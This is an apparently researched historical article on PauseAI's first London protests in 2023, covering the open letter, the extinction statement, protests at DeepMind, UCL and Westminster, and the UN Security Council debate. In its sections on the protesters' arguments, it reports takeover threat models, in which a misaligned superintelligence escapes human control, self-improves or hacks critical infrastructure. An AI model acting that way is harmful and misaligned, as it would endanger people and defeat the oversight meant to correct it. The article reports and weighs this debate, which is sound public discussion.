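# PauseAI's first London protests, May to July 2023

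## Where the call for a pause came from, spring 2023

PauseAI is a volunteer campaign that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. It held its first London protests between May and July 2023, first outside the King's Cross offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and then outside government buildings in Westminster. Between two and seven people attended each one. The demand for a pause came from an open letter that had made international news in March, before the campaign began.

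### GPT-4 and the open letter

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to write by adjusting itself to enormous quantities of text. This learning phase, called training, takes so much computing power for the largest models that only big companies and data centres can do it. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that GPT-4 could explain mathematical concepts and had passed a simulated bar exam for lawyers in OpenAI's own testing.

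The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, followed about a week later with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and "for at least 6 months". They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the important developers. If the labs could not manage a pause quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

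On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. In the press release for a protest in Brussels on 23 May, PauseAI (2023) said more than 27,000 people had signed, mostly AI researchers and prominent technologists. By July, PauseAI (2023) put the total at more than 33,000, but the institute's own page showed only 31,810 three years later. Either the institute removed some signatures or the July figure was too high. Anyone could add a name through an online form, so the total is better evidence of how widely the letter spread than of what experts thought.

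The large labs did not stop. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that he saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved", because other companies might carry on, Fortune (2023) reported. In April, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time. In May he told a US Senate hearing that the company had no plans to begin training GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

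According to Altman, OpenAI would not work on GPT-5 during the months the letter covered. This fell short of the pause the signatories wanted, because he was describing only his own company's schedule, which outsiders could not verify and which did not bind competitors. The Decoder expected Google to release Gemini, its most powerful system to date, later that year. PauseAI's complaint in July that no company had complied was fair.

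### The extinction statement

On 30 May, about a week after the first London protests, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories ranked the danger of human extinction from AI with "pandemics and nuclear war" and called for the world to treat it as a priority. Extinction is the extreme case of what researchers call existential risk, the risk that something kills all people or permanently ruins humanity's future.

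More than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed the AI extinction statement by the day of its release, Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They included the lab leaders Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems. A month later, PauseAI (2023) wrote in its notice for a protest in Westminster that virtually all AI labs had signed the statement. However, the signatories were individuals, and they included no leader of Meta, one of the largest developers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

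More importantly, the new statement dropped the contentious call for a pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, which helps to explain how Altman could sign it after criticising the March letter. The lab heads had endorsed the protesters' premise but not their remedy. Some critics rejected the premise too. In the Euronews report *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, Khatsenkova (2023) cited Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, who mocked the statement as tech leaders overpromising their product. Others said the public should worry first about the biased and incorrect answers that AI systems were already giving.

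### Why the protesters feared AGI

The protesters were worried less about GPT-4 than about the artificial general intelligence (AGI) that might come after it, a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The fullest early statement of the campaign's argument is a summer 2023 essay by Otto Barten, director of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, and Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder.

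PauseAI's argument for a pause began with the speed of AI progress. In its May press release, it cited a 2020 forecast that an AI system would pass university entrance exams by 2050, and credited GPT-4 with doing so in March 2023. One badly missed forecast is a better reason to distrust forecasts than to expect the next advance to come just as early. Barten and Meindertsma then argued that progress could accelerate sharply once AI reached the human level. AI research is intellectual work, so a system that could do most such work could help build a better system, which could then build a better one. They expected this loop to end in superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

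Barten and Meindertsma next argued that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system act on the values and goals that people intend. Even existing models sometimes pursue the wrong goal outside the limited conditions of their training, and OpenAI itself called the alignment of superintelligence an open research question. Humans have driven many species to extinction as a side effect of growing food and expanding their economies, and the essay claimed that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal could do the same to humans without hating them. Engineers usually learn from failures, but humans might not survive the first failure of this kind. "Solve alignment first" was among the slogans that PauseAI (2023) suggested for the May protests.

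The protesters argued that competition kept the labs from slowing down by themselves. A company that stopped alone would give up its position and remove little of the danger, because its rivals would continue. Barten and Meindertsma contrasted OpenAI, which tested and adjusted GPT-4 for seven months before release, with Google, which they said had hurried out its PaLM 2 model without mentioning similar safety tests. Meindertsma told Khatsenkova that "nations compete just like companies compete," so he wanted an international summit to agree on a pause.

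Of these steps, the one about competition has the best support, since Pichai had said much the same from the industry's side. The claim that people would certainly lose to a superintelligence is the most open to challenge. Barten and Meindertsma compared the situation to a chess game against Magnus Carlsen, whose victory is predictable even though his moves are not. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the essay also appeared, objected that we know Carlsen's strength from his many past games, whereas no record exists of conflicts between humans and AI. The reader added that the cleverer side can lose from a bad starting position, and claimed to be able to beat the chess program Stockfish if it played without its queen. Another reader answered that an AI would have great advantages in speed and knowledge, and asked what would count as proof short of a catastrophe.

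The objection weakens the analogy more than it weakens the case for a pause, which needs only a serious chance of disaster. Nobody could say how large that chance was. In May, PauseAI wrote that half of AI researchers put the likelihood that superhuman AI would end humanity at 10% or more, and asked whether readers would board an aeroplane with those odds. In June, it cited a different survey, of AI safety researchers, whose estimates ran from 2% to 98% and averaged 30%, and conceded that the field had no consensus. People who choose to work on AI safety are presumably more worried than most, and such a wide spread suggests intuition more than calculation. But even 2% is high for an event that would kill everyone.

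### PauseAI and its proposal

Meindertsma was a software engineer who ran a small development firm in the Netherlands and had been reading about AI safety for several years. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he founded the campaign in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job on hold to run it. Fortune (2026) reported that the open letter inspired the name. He told Khatsenkova that he saw "a real chance" of someone inventing a superintelligent machine within the next couple of months. That did not happen, but the fear explains why he and the first volunteers began protesting so quickly. He was most afraid of hacking, particularly by an AI that could find "zero-day" flaws, security holes still unknown to a program's makers, in the software behind power grids or weapons. By mid-June the campaign had nearly 300 members.

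PauseAI set out its demands in a proposal that it has revised over time. In the version of October 2024, PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty, signed by all members of the United Nations, with three main elements:

- An international AI safety agency, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models.
- Developers could train general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety.
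- They could deploy a model only after tests had found no dangerous capabilities in it.

The proposal also defines "more powerful than GPT-4". A model counts if it has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or if developers expect it to outperform GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, are exempt. Inspectors would enforce the rule by tracking the specialised chips that training requires, visiting data centres and monitoring energy use, and whistleblowers would be encouraged. These details date from more than a year after the London protests, but Barten and Meindertsma had proposed the main points by the summer of 2023. They called on governments to prohibit the training of any model likely to exceed GPT-4, judge this by the amount of computation, and set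 up an international agency.

PauseAI asked for considerably more than the signatories of the open letter, who had called for a pause of at least six months. It named no end date and wrote that if alignment turned out to be unsolvable, governments should never allow such training. The campaign also expected training to become cheaper, until a few thousand dollars might pay for a potentially superintelligent model. It suggested limits on publishing new training methods and even on improving computer hardware, which would affect far more than a few large companies.

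The conditions for ending the pause were the least developed part of the proposal. On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), Meindertsma said that developers should resume only when they could build "provably safe" AI, with a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. The host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that an AI able to find security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so it was hard to see what such a guarantee could cover. Meindertsma admitted that he did not know how to build a provably safe system or exactly how to define one, and that his proposal was "a bit vague". He defended it by saying that a pause is reversible and the creation of a superhuman intelligence may not be. That is a reasonable argument for pausing before the details are settled, but companies would still not know what they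 had to do to resume.

### Why London mattered

Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London. Foot (2023) put the value of its King's Cross offices at £400 million in a local newspaper report, *Watch out! The robots are coming*. Barten and Meindertsma placed the world's leading labs in the United States and the United Kingdom, and argued that each government could impose a national pause at very short notice. A global pause, agreed between states, would have to follow. Britain had some leverage, but a British pause would have applied only to DeepMind and not to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google might have moved its training runs abroad.

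London also had people who already took the subject seriously. The protesters claimed in June, without giving figures, that no other country had such a concentration of AI safety experts. This mattered for recruitment because many of the early protesters, Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking, were AI engineers, software engineers and others with technical backgrounds.

The British government was interested in AI but unconvinced that it should restrain the industry. On 29 March, as the open letter was making the news, ministers published an AI policy paper that promised to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted. By late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was speaking of regulatory "guard rails", according to Foot, and in June his government announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety that autumn.

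## The protests outside Google DeepMind, May 2023

Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student at University College London (UCL), organised PauseAI's first London protests. He planned four days of them, beginning less than two months after the open letter. He hoped for up to 30 people, but the only detailed report describes two.

### The plan

In its notice for the protests, PauseAI gave these times and places:

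- Friday 19 May, 12:00 to 14:00, outside Google DeepMind in King's Cross
- Saturday 20 and Sunday 21 May, 12:00 to 14:00, outside the Effective Altruism Global conference in Wapping
- Monday 22 May, 17:00 to 20:00, outside Google DeepMind again

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of them regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The organisers went to the conference to find recruits and did not object to it.

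The organisers' main demand was a moratorium on developing AGI. Another version of the invitation called for a global moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, the limit used in the open letter. The second wording is easier to apply, because a company can always deny that its next model will amount to AGI. The organisers also wanted to alert the public, put "social pressure" on DeepMind and other AI companies, and build a movement, perhaps with weekly protests.

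None of these aims mentioned Rishi Sunak or his ministers. The suggested slogans included "Global AI summit, now" and "Global AI treaty, now". Only governments could deliver such a summit or treaty, but the organisers expected to meet DeepMind employees, passers-by and conference-goers.

The organisers wanted to be "informative, inclusive and even humorous rather than confrontational and disruptive". Speeches were more likely than chanting, and costumes were possible. They promised a lawful, "non-arrestable" protest on the public pavement and asked everyone to read a code of conduct beforehand.

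Some of the other slogans were questions, such as "What if we can't pull the plug?" and "We killed off the Neanderthals; will AI kill us off?" Another put the risk of "blowing up the planet" at more than 1% and attributed this estimate to AI researchers. It seems to come from a remark by Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, which PauseAI quoted in a press release that week. Tallinn had said that nobody he had met in the AI labs put the risk from training the next generation of models below 1%, so the slogan presented one investor's account of his conversations as the view of AI researchers in general.

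Stewart had little time to prepare. He had a two-person banner printed, or planned to, but decided against printing placards or flyers in bulk because he was not sure which messages would work. He planned to hand out copies of the open letter instead. Two people accepted the online invitation, and two others replied that they might come.

### Two protesters and a plate of brownies

Foot covered the protest in the 26 May issue of the Camden New Journal, a local weekly. He found Stewart and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old AI research engineer, with a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. They stressed that DeepMind was not their only target.

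Miller, who later became director of PauseAI UK, confirmed the number to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. He said that Stewart had organised the first protest, that he himself had shown up, and that "there were just the two of us". The Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* also mentions a "two-man protest", but the Tribune is a sister paper of the Camden New Journal and was probably relying on the original report.

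Stewart told Foot that until recently people had expected human-level AI to take decades, but that some now spoke of years or even months. Because of this urgency, he thought AI was "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change". He also worried about the economic disruption AI was already causing. He cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had described the algorithms that select posts on social media as humanity's "first contact with AI". Stewart thought humanity had lost that first encounter, and that the results were polarisation, addiction, mental health problems and a loss of trust in information. The systems now in development could be far more powerful.

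The shortest of those forecasts, that human-level AI would arrive within months, was wrong. Social media is a fair example of a technology that spread before anyone understood its effects. It is a weaker argument for the ban Stewart wanted on training models beyond GPT-4, because that ban would not have affected social media algorithms.

Miller thought people would notice the danger too late. He said AI becomes more "fun and useful" as it becomes more dangerous, until at some point "it goes the other way". He feared that a "take-off", the self-improvement loop Barten and Meindertsma also described, could suddenly make an AI smarter than Albert Einstein. The speed of the loop depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. If improvements became harder to find, or each one needed new chips and months of training, people would have more time to react than Miller feared.

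He also compared AI with climate change, which experts had warned about before the public became concerned. After the extinction statement of 30 May, he could cite many more experts. But those warning about superintelligence were describing systems that nobody had built, without the decades of measurements that climate scientists had.

Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind, so he quoted its website, where the company promised to act as "responsible pioneers" and asked how people could build systems that "reliably behave in ways we want". This is roughly the alignment problem, so DeepMind agreed with the protesters that the question was open, but not that developers should stop until they had an answer. Foot mentioned no conversations between the protesters and DeepMind's staff.

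### Which of the four days took place

Foot did not give the date of the protest, but he wrote that job cuts at the telecoms company BT dominated the news that day. BT announced the cuts on Thursday 18 May, according to Associated Press' *UK telecom company BT plans to shed up to 55,000 jobs* (2023). Foot's account therefore fits the protest planned for Friday 19 May much better than the one on Monday 22 May. He presented the BT plan as an example of AI threatening jobs, but BT expected AI to replace only some of the workers.

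However, Foot wrote that the protest coincided with others in San Francisco and Brussels, neither of which was due to start on the Friday. He was probably repeating what the organisers had told him about a week of protests.

The evidence for the Monday is weaker. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, published in Fortune on Wednesday 24 May, Kahn (2023) wrote that PauseAI protesters had begun picketing DeepMind "earlier this week". Taken literally, this means somebody was there on Monday, though Kahn may have been thinking loosely of the previous Friday. He did not say how many people took part. Nobody appears to have reported on the weekend recruitment outside the conference, so we know only that it was announced. PauseAI later listed the London protest under the dates "19th - 22nd of May", but these are just the planned dates.

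### Which protest was PauseAI's first

PauseAI describes a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as its first public action on its website. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, repeats the claim. But PauseAI's own list of past protests dates the Brussels protest to 23 May, after those in London on 19 to 22 May and San Francisco on 20 May.

The list gives the correct order. Foot's report and Miller's recollection both support a London protest before the Brussels one, and the BT news makes 19 May the likely date. Even if Foot visited on the Monday, the London protest would still have been a day before Brussels, but the San Francisco protest might then have been first.

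The San Francisco protesters planned to picket OpenAI's headquarters for three days from 1 pm on 20 May. In their notice, *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), they called for an international AI safety summit involving both policymakers and the public. The Brussels protesters chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but they too addressed their demands to governments, particularly the European Union. In the press release, PauseAI called for a summit because countries, like companies, had reasons not to be the first to stop.

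This was a clearer political demand than the one in London. It was also more cautious about a national pause than Barten and Meindertsma were that summer.

The mistaken version probably spread because the Brussels protest got better press coverage. Politico, which politicians and officials read closely, published an article about the five protesters there on 24 May, and Euronews followed in June. The London protest got one report, in a local weekly. Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, lived in the Netherlands, and the Brussels press release appeared in Dutch as well as English, so he may also have remembered the protest closest to him as the start of the campaign. Once the claim was on PauseAI's own website, journalists had little reason to doubt it.

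### The protest at Sam Altman's talk

On Wednesday 24 May, Sam Altman spoke at UCL during a world tour for OpenAI, and protesters met the audience at the door. PauseAI lists this protest as "not officially PauseAI". Stewart helped to organise it and told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, though the two shared many goals. This is surprising, because he had organised a PauseAI protest five days earlier. PauseAI was only a few weeks old, and the distinction between its volunteers and other worried students was probably not very clear.

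Kahn counted about half a dozen young men with signs. Beside them, the queue for the 985-seat auditorium stretched most of the way down the block. One protester used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. The protesters sometimes stopped chanting to talk with audience members. Their leaflet was titled "OpenAI: stop trying to build AGI".

Stewart again spoke of both present dangers (jobs, bias, misinformation and polarisation) and existential threats that he thought were not far away. He asked for the same pause as PauseAI, and cited a survey in which 48% of AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly grave outcome. This was presumably the survey behind PauseAI's claim about "half of AI researchers".

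Another protester was Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who studied existential risk and solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight). He told The Verge (*Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*) that Altman might be "selling a grift", and that he hoped this was true. Futerman said that in that case OpenAI was exaggerating the abilities of systems that already did enough harm to justify stopping them, but that if Altman was right about where the technology was going, the dangers were far bigger.

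Futerman's argument was a clever reply to critics who saw talk of superintelligence as a distraction. One of them was Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She told The Verge that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future", and she wanted attention on existing problems such as faulty predictive policing and racially biased facial recognition. The argument gave both camps a reason to oppose OpenAI, but they did not need the same remedy, because regulators could deal with biased software through rules on how companies use it, without halting the training of larger models.

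Inside, Altman told the audience that AI would "lift all of the world up" and that aligning superintelligence was "a technically solvable problem". He accepted that global rules would be appropriate if somebody built a superintelligence, and wanted the world to treat the largest systems at least as seriously as nuclear material. He feared too much regulation of smaller companies and open-source developers. His position on superintelligence was closer to the protesters' than they made it sound over the megaphone, and they differed mainly on whether developers should carry on in the meantime.

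Altman came outside afterwards to talk to the protesters. Stewart told The Verge that they had spent about a minute discussing OpenAI's approach of developing more capable systems and their safeguards at the same time. "I left that conversation slightly more worried than I was before," he said, adding that he did not know what made Altman think the approach would work.

Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), drawing on a report in The Guardian, gives a fuller account of an exchange between Altman and a student. The student asked why anyone should risk building AGI if both of them thought it could be significantly dangerous, and told Altman to work on making AI systems safe instead. Altman agreed that a race towards AGI was bad, but said that safety required "capability progress", meaning that developers had to build stronger systems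 to understand how they work. The student may have been Futerman, though Business Insider gave no name.

Altman had a point, because safety methods that work on a weak model may fail on a stronger one, and researchers cannot test them on a system that does not exist. But the same argument would justify building the next model, and the one after that, however dangerous they were. A developer that relies on this argument needs to say in advance what test result would make it stop, and Altman gave no such limit in the reported exchange. The protesters' position also had a problem, because they wanted alignment solved before anyone built the systems that might be needed to study it.

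Business Insider reported that the conversation took place at a talk for an Oxford University business society. That talk was a separate event at a London hotel, which an attendee described in VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman’s talk in London* (2023). The captions in that article date the talk to 23 May, but the host's invitation, Locals' *In Conversation with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI* (2023), gives noon on 24 May. The Verge reported that Altman met protesters at UCL, so Business Insider probably confused the two talks, although some students could have protested at both.

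The UCL protest drew far more coverage than the one at DeepMind, though only about six people took part. The Verge put the protesters in its headline and printed photographs of their signs, Kahn opened his article with them, and Gizmodo mentioned in passing that Altman had "dodged a few protestors". The reporters had come for Altman, who was meeting heads of government across Europe and made news that day by warning that OpenAI might leave the European Union, as Perrigo (2023) reported in Time in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. International media were already covering him, so the protesters became part of the story by standing at the entrance.

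The UCL protesters, like the pair at DeepMind, addressed a company and the public. Stewart told Kahn that he wanted to raise public awareness so that his group could then press politicians to regulate AI. Altman, who had more direct access to politicians, went from UCL to dinner with Sunak.

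## The protests in Westminster, June and July 2023

In June and July 2023, PauseAI moved its London protests from AI companies to the government. It lists four protests in those months, all within a few minutes' walk of Parliament. The volunteers first asked for a British pause and then for a global one.

| Date | Place | Announced time | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 8 June | Parliament Square | Not known | Not known | Probably seven |
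| Thursday 29 June | Office for AI, 100 Parliament Street | 16:00 to 18:00 | A British pause | Not known |
| Thursday 13 July | Foreign Office, King Charles Street | 16:30 to 17:30 | A global pause | Not known |
| Tuesday 18 July | Foreign Office, King Charles Street | 16:30 to 17:30 | A global pause | Not known |

### What the government wanted

Rishi Sunak's government wanted to reduce the dangers of AI and also to make Britain better at building and using it. It funded the second aim first. On 24 April, ministers committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce was "responsible for accelerating the UK's capability" in the technology, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, and ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on AI for public services.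 About £900 million more would pay for computing power, including a new supercomputer. The plan also covered safety, partly because ministers thought it would help businesses and the public trust and adopt these systems.

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May, the day of the protest at UCL. He told them about his ambition to "advance capability in AI", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), and they agreed to work with the taskforce.

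On 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. Countries, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks, according to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Ministers cited the experts who had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons the week before, but did not propose stopping any training. In the same announcement they welcomed the American data company Palantir's decision to make Britain its European base for AI development. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both praised the summit, which placed no demands on their companies beyond what they had already said they wanted.

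Five days later, Sunak told a technology conference that Britain had to act quickly to stay one of the world's "tech capitals" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). On 18 June, the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote a yearly report on the state of AI, chair of the taskforce. By then ministers were putting more weight on safety. Hogarth's team would concentrate on safety research in the months before the summit, and the AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The taskforce would still help build British capabilities in foundation models.

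### Parliament Square, 8 June

The protest on 8 June is the least documented. PauseAI's list of past protests gives its date and place but no hour, organiser or demand.

A Wired reporter saw seven young men protesting near Parliament, partly in support of the summit, probably on 8 June. This is the only headcount from any of the Westminster protests. The article doesn't date the scene, but Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, so the protest can't have been earlier. That leaves two protests on PauseAI's list, those of 8 and 29 June. The later one is possible because the Office for AI was just off Parliament Square and PauseAI sometimes gave the square as its address. But by then the protesters were warning that the summit might come too late, so a show of support fits better with 8 June, the day after the announcement.

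Campaigners had good reason to be pleased. One of PauseAI's slogans in May had been "Global AI summit, now", and a government had just called one. The Campaign for AI Safety, an Australian group that publicised PauseAI's protests in its newsletters, wrote that the welcome for Palantir had "raised many eyebrows" but that most people saw the summit as a positive step. It was also encouraged that Marc Warner sat on the government's AI Council, an advisory body, because he had said it might become necessary to ban powerful AGI systems. But the summit Sunak had offered would discuss risks while the companies went on training, without agreeing on the pause PauseAI wanted.

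### The Office for AI, 29 June

PauseAI called a protest for 29 June at the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit. It urged Sunak to "lead by example" by pausing the development of more dangerous systems in Britain before the summit. The protest notice did not name an individual organiser.

Samoylov, who ran the Campaign for AI Safety, advertised the protest to the group's supporters and later wrote that activists had gathered at Parliament Square, without saying how many (Samoylov, 2023). This account makes it likely that the protest took place, though Samoylov was campaigning from Australia and was probably repeating the London volunteers' reports. There seems to be no press coverage of the protest.

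The protesters argued that a British pause would buy time and set a precedent for other countries, and that Britain had the experts to work out safety requirements that the summit could then adopt. They also accused Sunak of contradicting himself. He had tweeted that the taskforce would "dramatically speed up UK AI capability", while its new chair had written a Financial Times article headed "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI".

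PauseAI had found a real tension but described its history wrongly. It called Hogarth's team the "AI Safety Taskforce" and wrote that Sunak had introduced it the week before. The team was still officially the Foundation Model Taskforce, ministers had funded it in April, and its stated purpose from the beginning had been to speed up British progress. The emphasis on safety had grown since then, so government policy was moving slightly in the protesters' direction. "Capability" was also a vague word. It could mean buying existing chatbots for hospitals, which the government could have done during a pause because it didn't require training anything more powerful than GPT-4, or building its own frontier models, which a pause would have ruled out.

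The press release also gave 30% as AI safety researchers' average estimate of the risk of extinction, a figure from a small 2021 survey. A researcher sent the survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Of the 44 who replied, none gave DeepMind as their employer.

More importantly, the 30% was the average estimate of how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical research on AI safety. The survey did not ask about extinction, and people might survive in such a future but lose most of what they could have achieved. A few respondents gave very high numbers, which raised the average; the median was 20%. A second question, about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, had a higher average of about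 40%, so PauseAI had not picked the highest figure. Another survey from the same period, which asked about existential catastrophe from AI, found an average of 23% and a median of 10%.

These are alarming answers from people who knew the subject, but a minister could not determine from 44 replies how likely extinction is. The researcher who ran the survey had warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from it. PauseAI left both the warning and the sample size out of its press release, which also contained the mistaken claim that the labs had signed the extinction statement.

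Both claims had already appeared, in nearly the same words, in the press release for a protest in Melbourne on 16 June, because the volunteers were working from a template and changing the name of the government. The Melbourne release urged the Australian government to "take the lead" on pausing AI, although none of the leading labs was Australian (PauseAI, 2023).

### The Foreign Office, 13 and 18 July

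The campaign's next target was the United Nations Security Council. Britain held its presidency in July and had arranged the Council's first formal meeting on AI for the 18th, which the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, would chair. PauseAI announced a one-hour protest outside the Foreign Office on 13 July, to urge the Council to "implement a global pause on the largest AI training runs". It announced a second protest for the day of the meeting, at the same place and time and with almost the same press release. The contact for the second was Alistair Stewart, who had organised the protest at DeepMind in May.

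Both protests took place. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported afterwards that advocates had gathered outside the Foreign Office on both dates, and PauseAI (2023) posted on 18 July that its protest had happened during the Council meeting. The meeting ended at 12.15 pm in New York, 5.15 pm in London, so a protest that kept to its announced hours would have overlapped with it by 45 minutes. But Cleverly was in New York. The protest on the 13th had a better chance of influencing the British position because officials were still preparing for the meeting.

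Neither PauseAI nor its Australian allies said how many people attended on either day. The allies did publish one other measure of British support, the number of signatures on a petition they had been promoting. The petition, by the UK campaigner Greg Colbourn, called for a global moratorium on AI development and had 38 signatures by early August.

The protesters singled out a remark by Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador to the UN, who had told a press conference that "artificial intelligence is not itself an actor". PauseAI took this as proof that she lacked technical expertise, and argued that government officials typically lack it and therefore underestimate the danger. One sentence is weak evidence for that, since Woodward may have meant that states and companies remain responsible for what their machines do, which PauseAI would hardly have disputed. But if she meant that AI could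 only be a tool in human hands, she was ruling out what worried the protesters most, that a system could pursue its own goals and escape human control.

The Security Council meeting was never likely to decide on a global pause. In its press release, PauseAI called it "the first moment where a global Pause could be decided upon", but also described it as a chance to hear experts and "start a discussion". The government had called it a "briefing" as early as 7 June, and did so again in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). The day before the meeting, Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, published a preview, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It explained that members would exchange views, and expected them to disagree about whether the Council should be dealing with AI at all. There was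 also no treaty to sign. The Campaign for AI Safety had been running a competition for law students to draft one, but the judges had not yet chosen a winner from the 43 entries.

### A national pause or a global one

In June the protesters wanted Britain to go first. In July they argued that competition kept companies from stopping voluntarily, that "national governments have a similar problem, as nations compete as well", and that only global measures would work. On the day of the Council meeting, PauseAI called a global pause "the only safe way forward".

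The two positions are compatible if a British pause is a step towards a global one. The protesters had claimed this in June, saying that a global pause "becomes far more likely if we implement a national one first". But their July argument gives a reason to doubt it. If governments keep going because they fear falling behind, a British pause would remove one competitor without reducing that fear in Washington or Beijing. They would follow Britain only if its example changed their minds, perhaps by showing that inspectors could enforce a halt or that the economic cost was bearable. The protesters did not explain why they expected this.

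Britain's position made the problem worse, because a national pause would have bound only DeepMind. As the host of an international summit, Britain could reasonably have hoped to gain some moral authority by pausing first, but it would have risked its most important AI company.

In the June press release, the protesters also made a more promising suggestion in passing, that Britain and the United States could pause together until the summit. This would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind at once, and because it would have lasted only a few months, neither country would have lost much ground to China. OpenAI would have given up little, since it was not about to train GPT-5, but Google had more to lose because Gemini was on the way. The pause would have tested whether rival companies could stop at the same time and whether officials could check that they had, which would have been useful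 to know at the summit. It would have been too short to make anyone safe, and the two governments would have faced the same decision again in the autumn.

PauseAI seems to have tailored its demand to each institution it addressed. It had already argued in Brussels in May that countries had reasons not to be the first to stop, so its July position predated its June one. Campaigners often do this, and it wasn't dishonest. But a British official who read both London press releases could have used the July release to argue against the June one.

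### What the Security Council did

The UN Security Council met on 18 July and took no decision. Its official record shows that the meeting closed without a vote when the list of speakers ran out.

The protesters outside the Foreign Office would have liked some of what diplomats heard. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of two outside experts invited to speak, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term, and proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI. The other expert, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private sector actors" and should learn to test the systems for dangerous abilities. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister wanted governments to agree on how to regulate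 and monitor the technology. But according to the summary in the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, none of the three invited speakers asked for a halt to training. Cleverly spoke of "momentous opportunities" as well as dangers, and promoted the autumn summit.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, came closest to the protesters' language when he said that humankind must have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments". He was asking for the means to stop an AI system in an emergency, whereas PauseAI wanted governments to pause AI development before an emergency arose, which Zhang did not propose. He also objected to countries that obstructed the technological development of others, so he would presumably have scrutinised any pause that preserved an American lead.

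Other members doubted that the discussion belonged in the Council. Brazil's ambassador, who opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, thought it "premature" to treat a mostly civilian technology as a matter of international security, and preferred the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, called the connection between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He said that an AI system had given him the same answer, but it had actually listed cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats. Russia wanted experts to establish the risks first, which Polyanskiy expected to take years.

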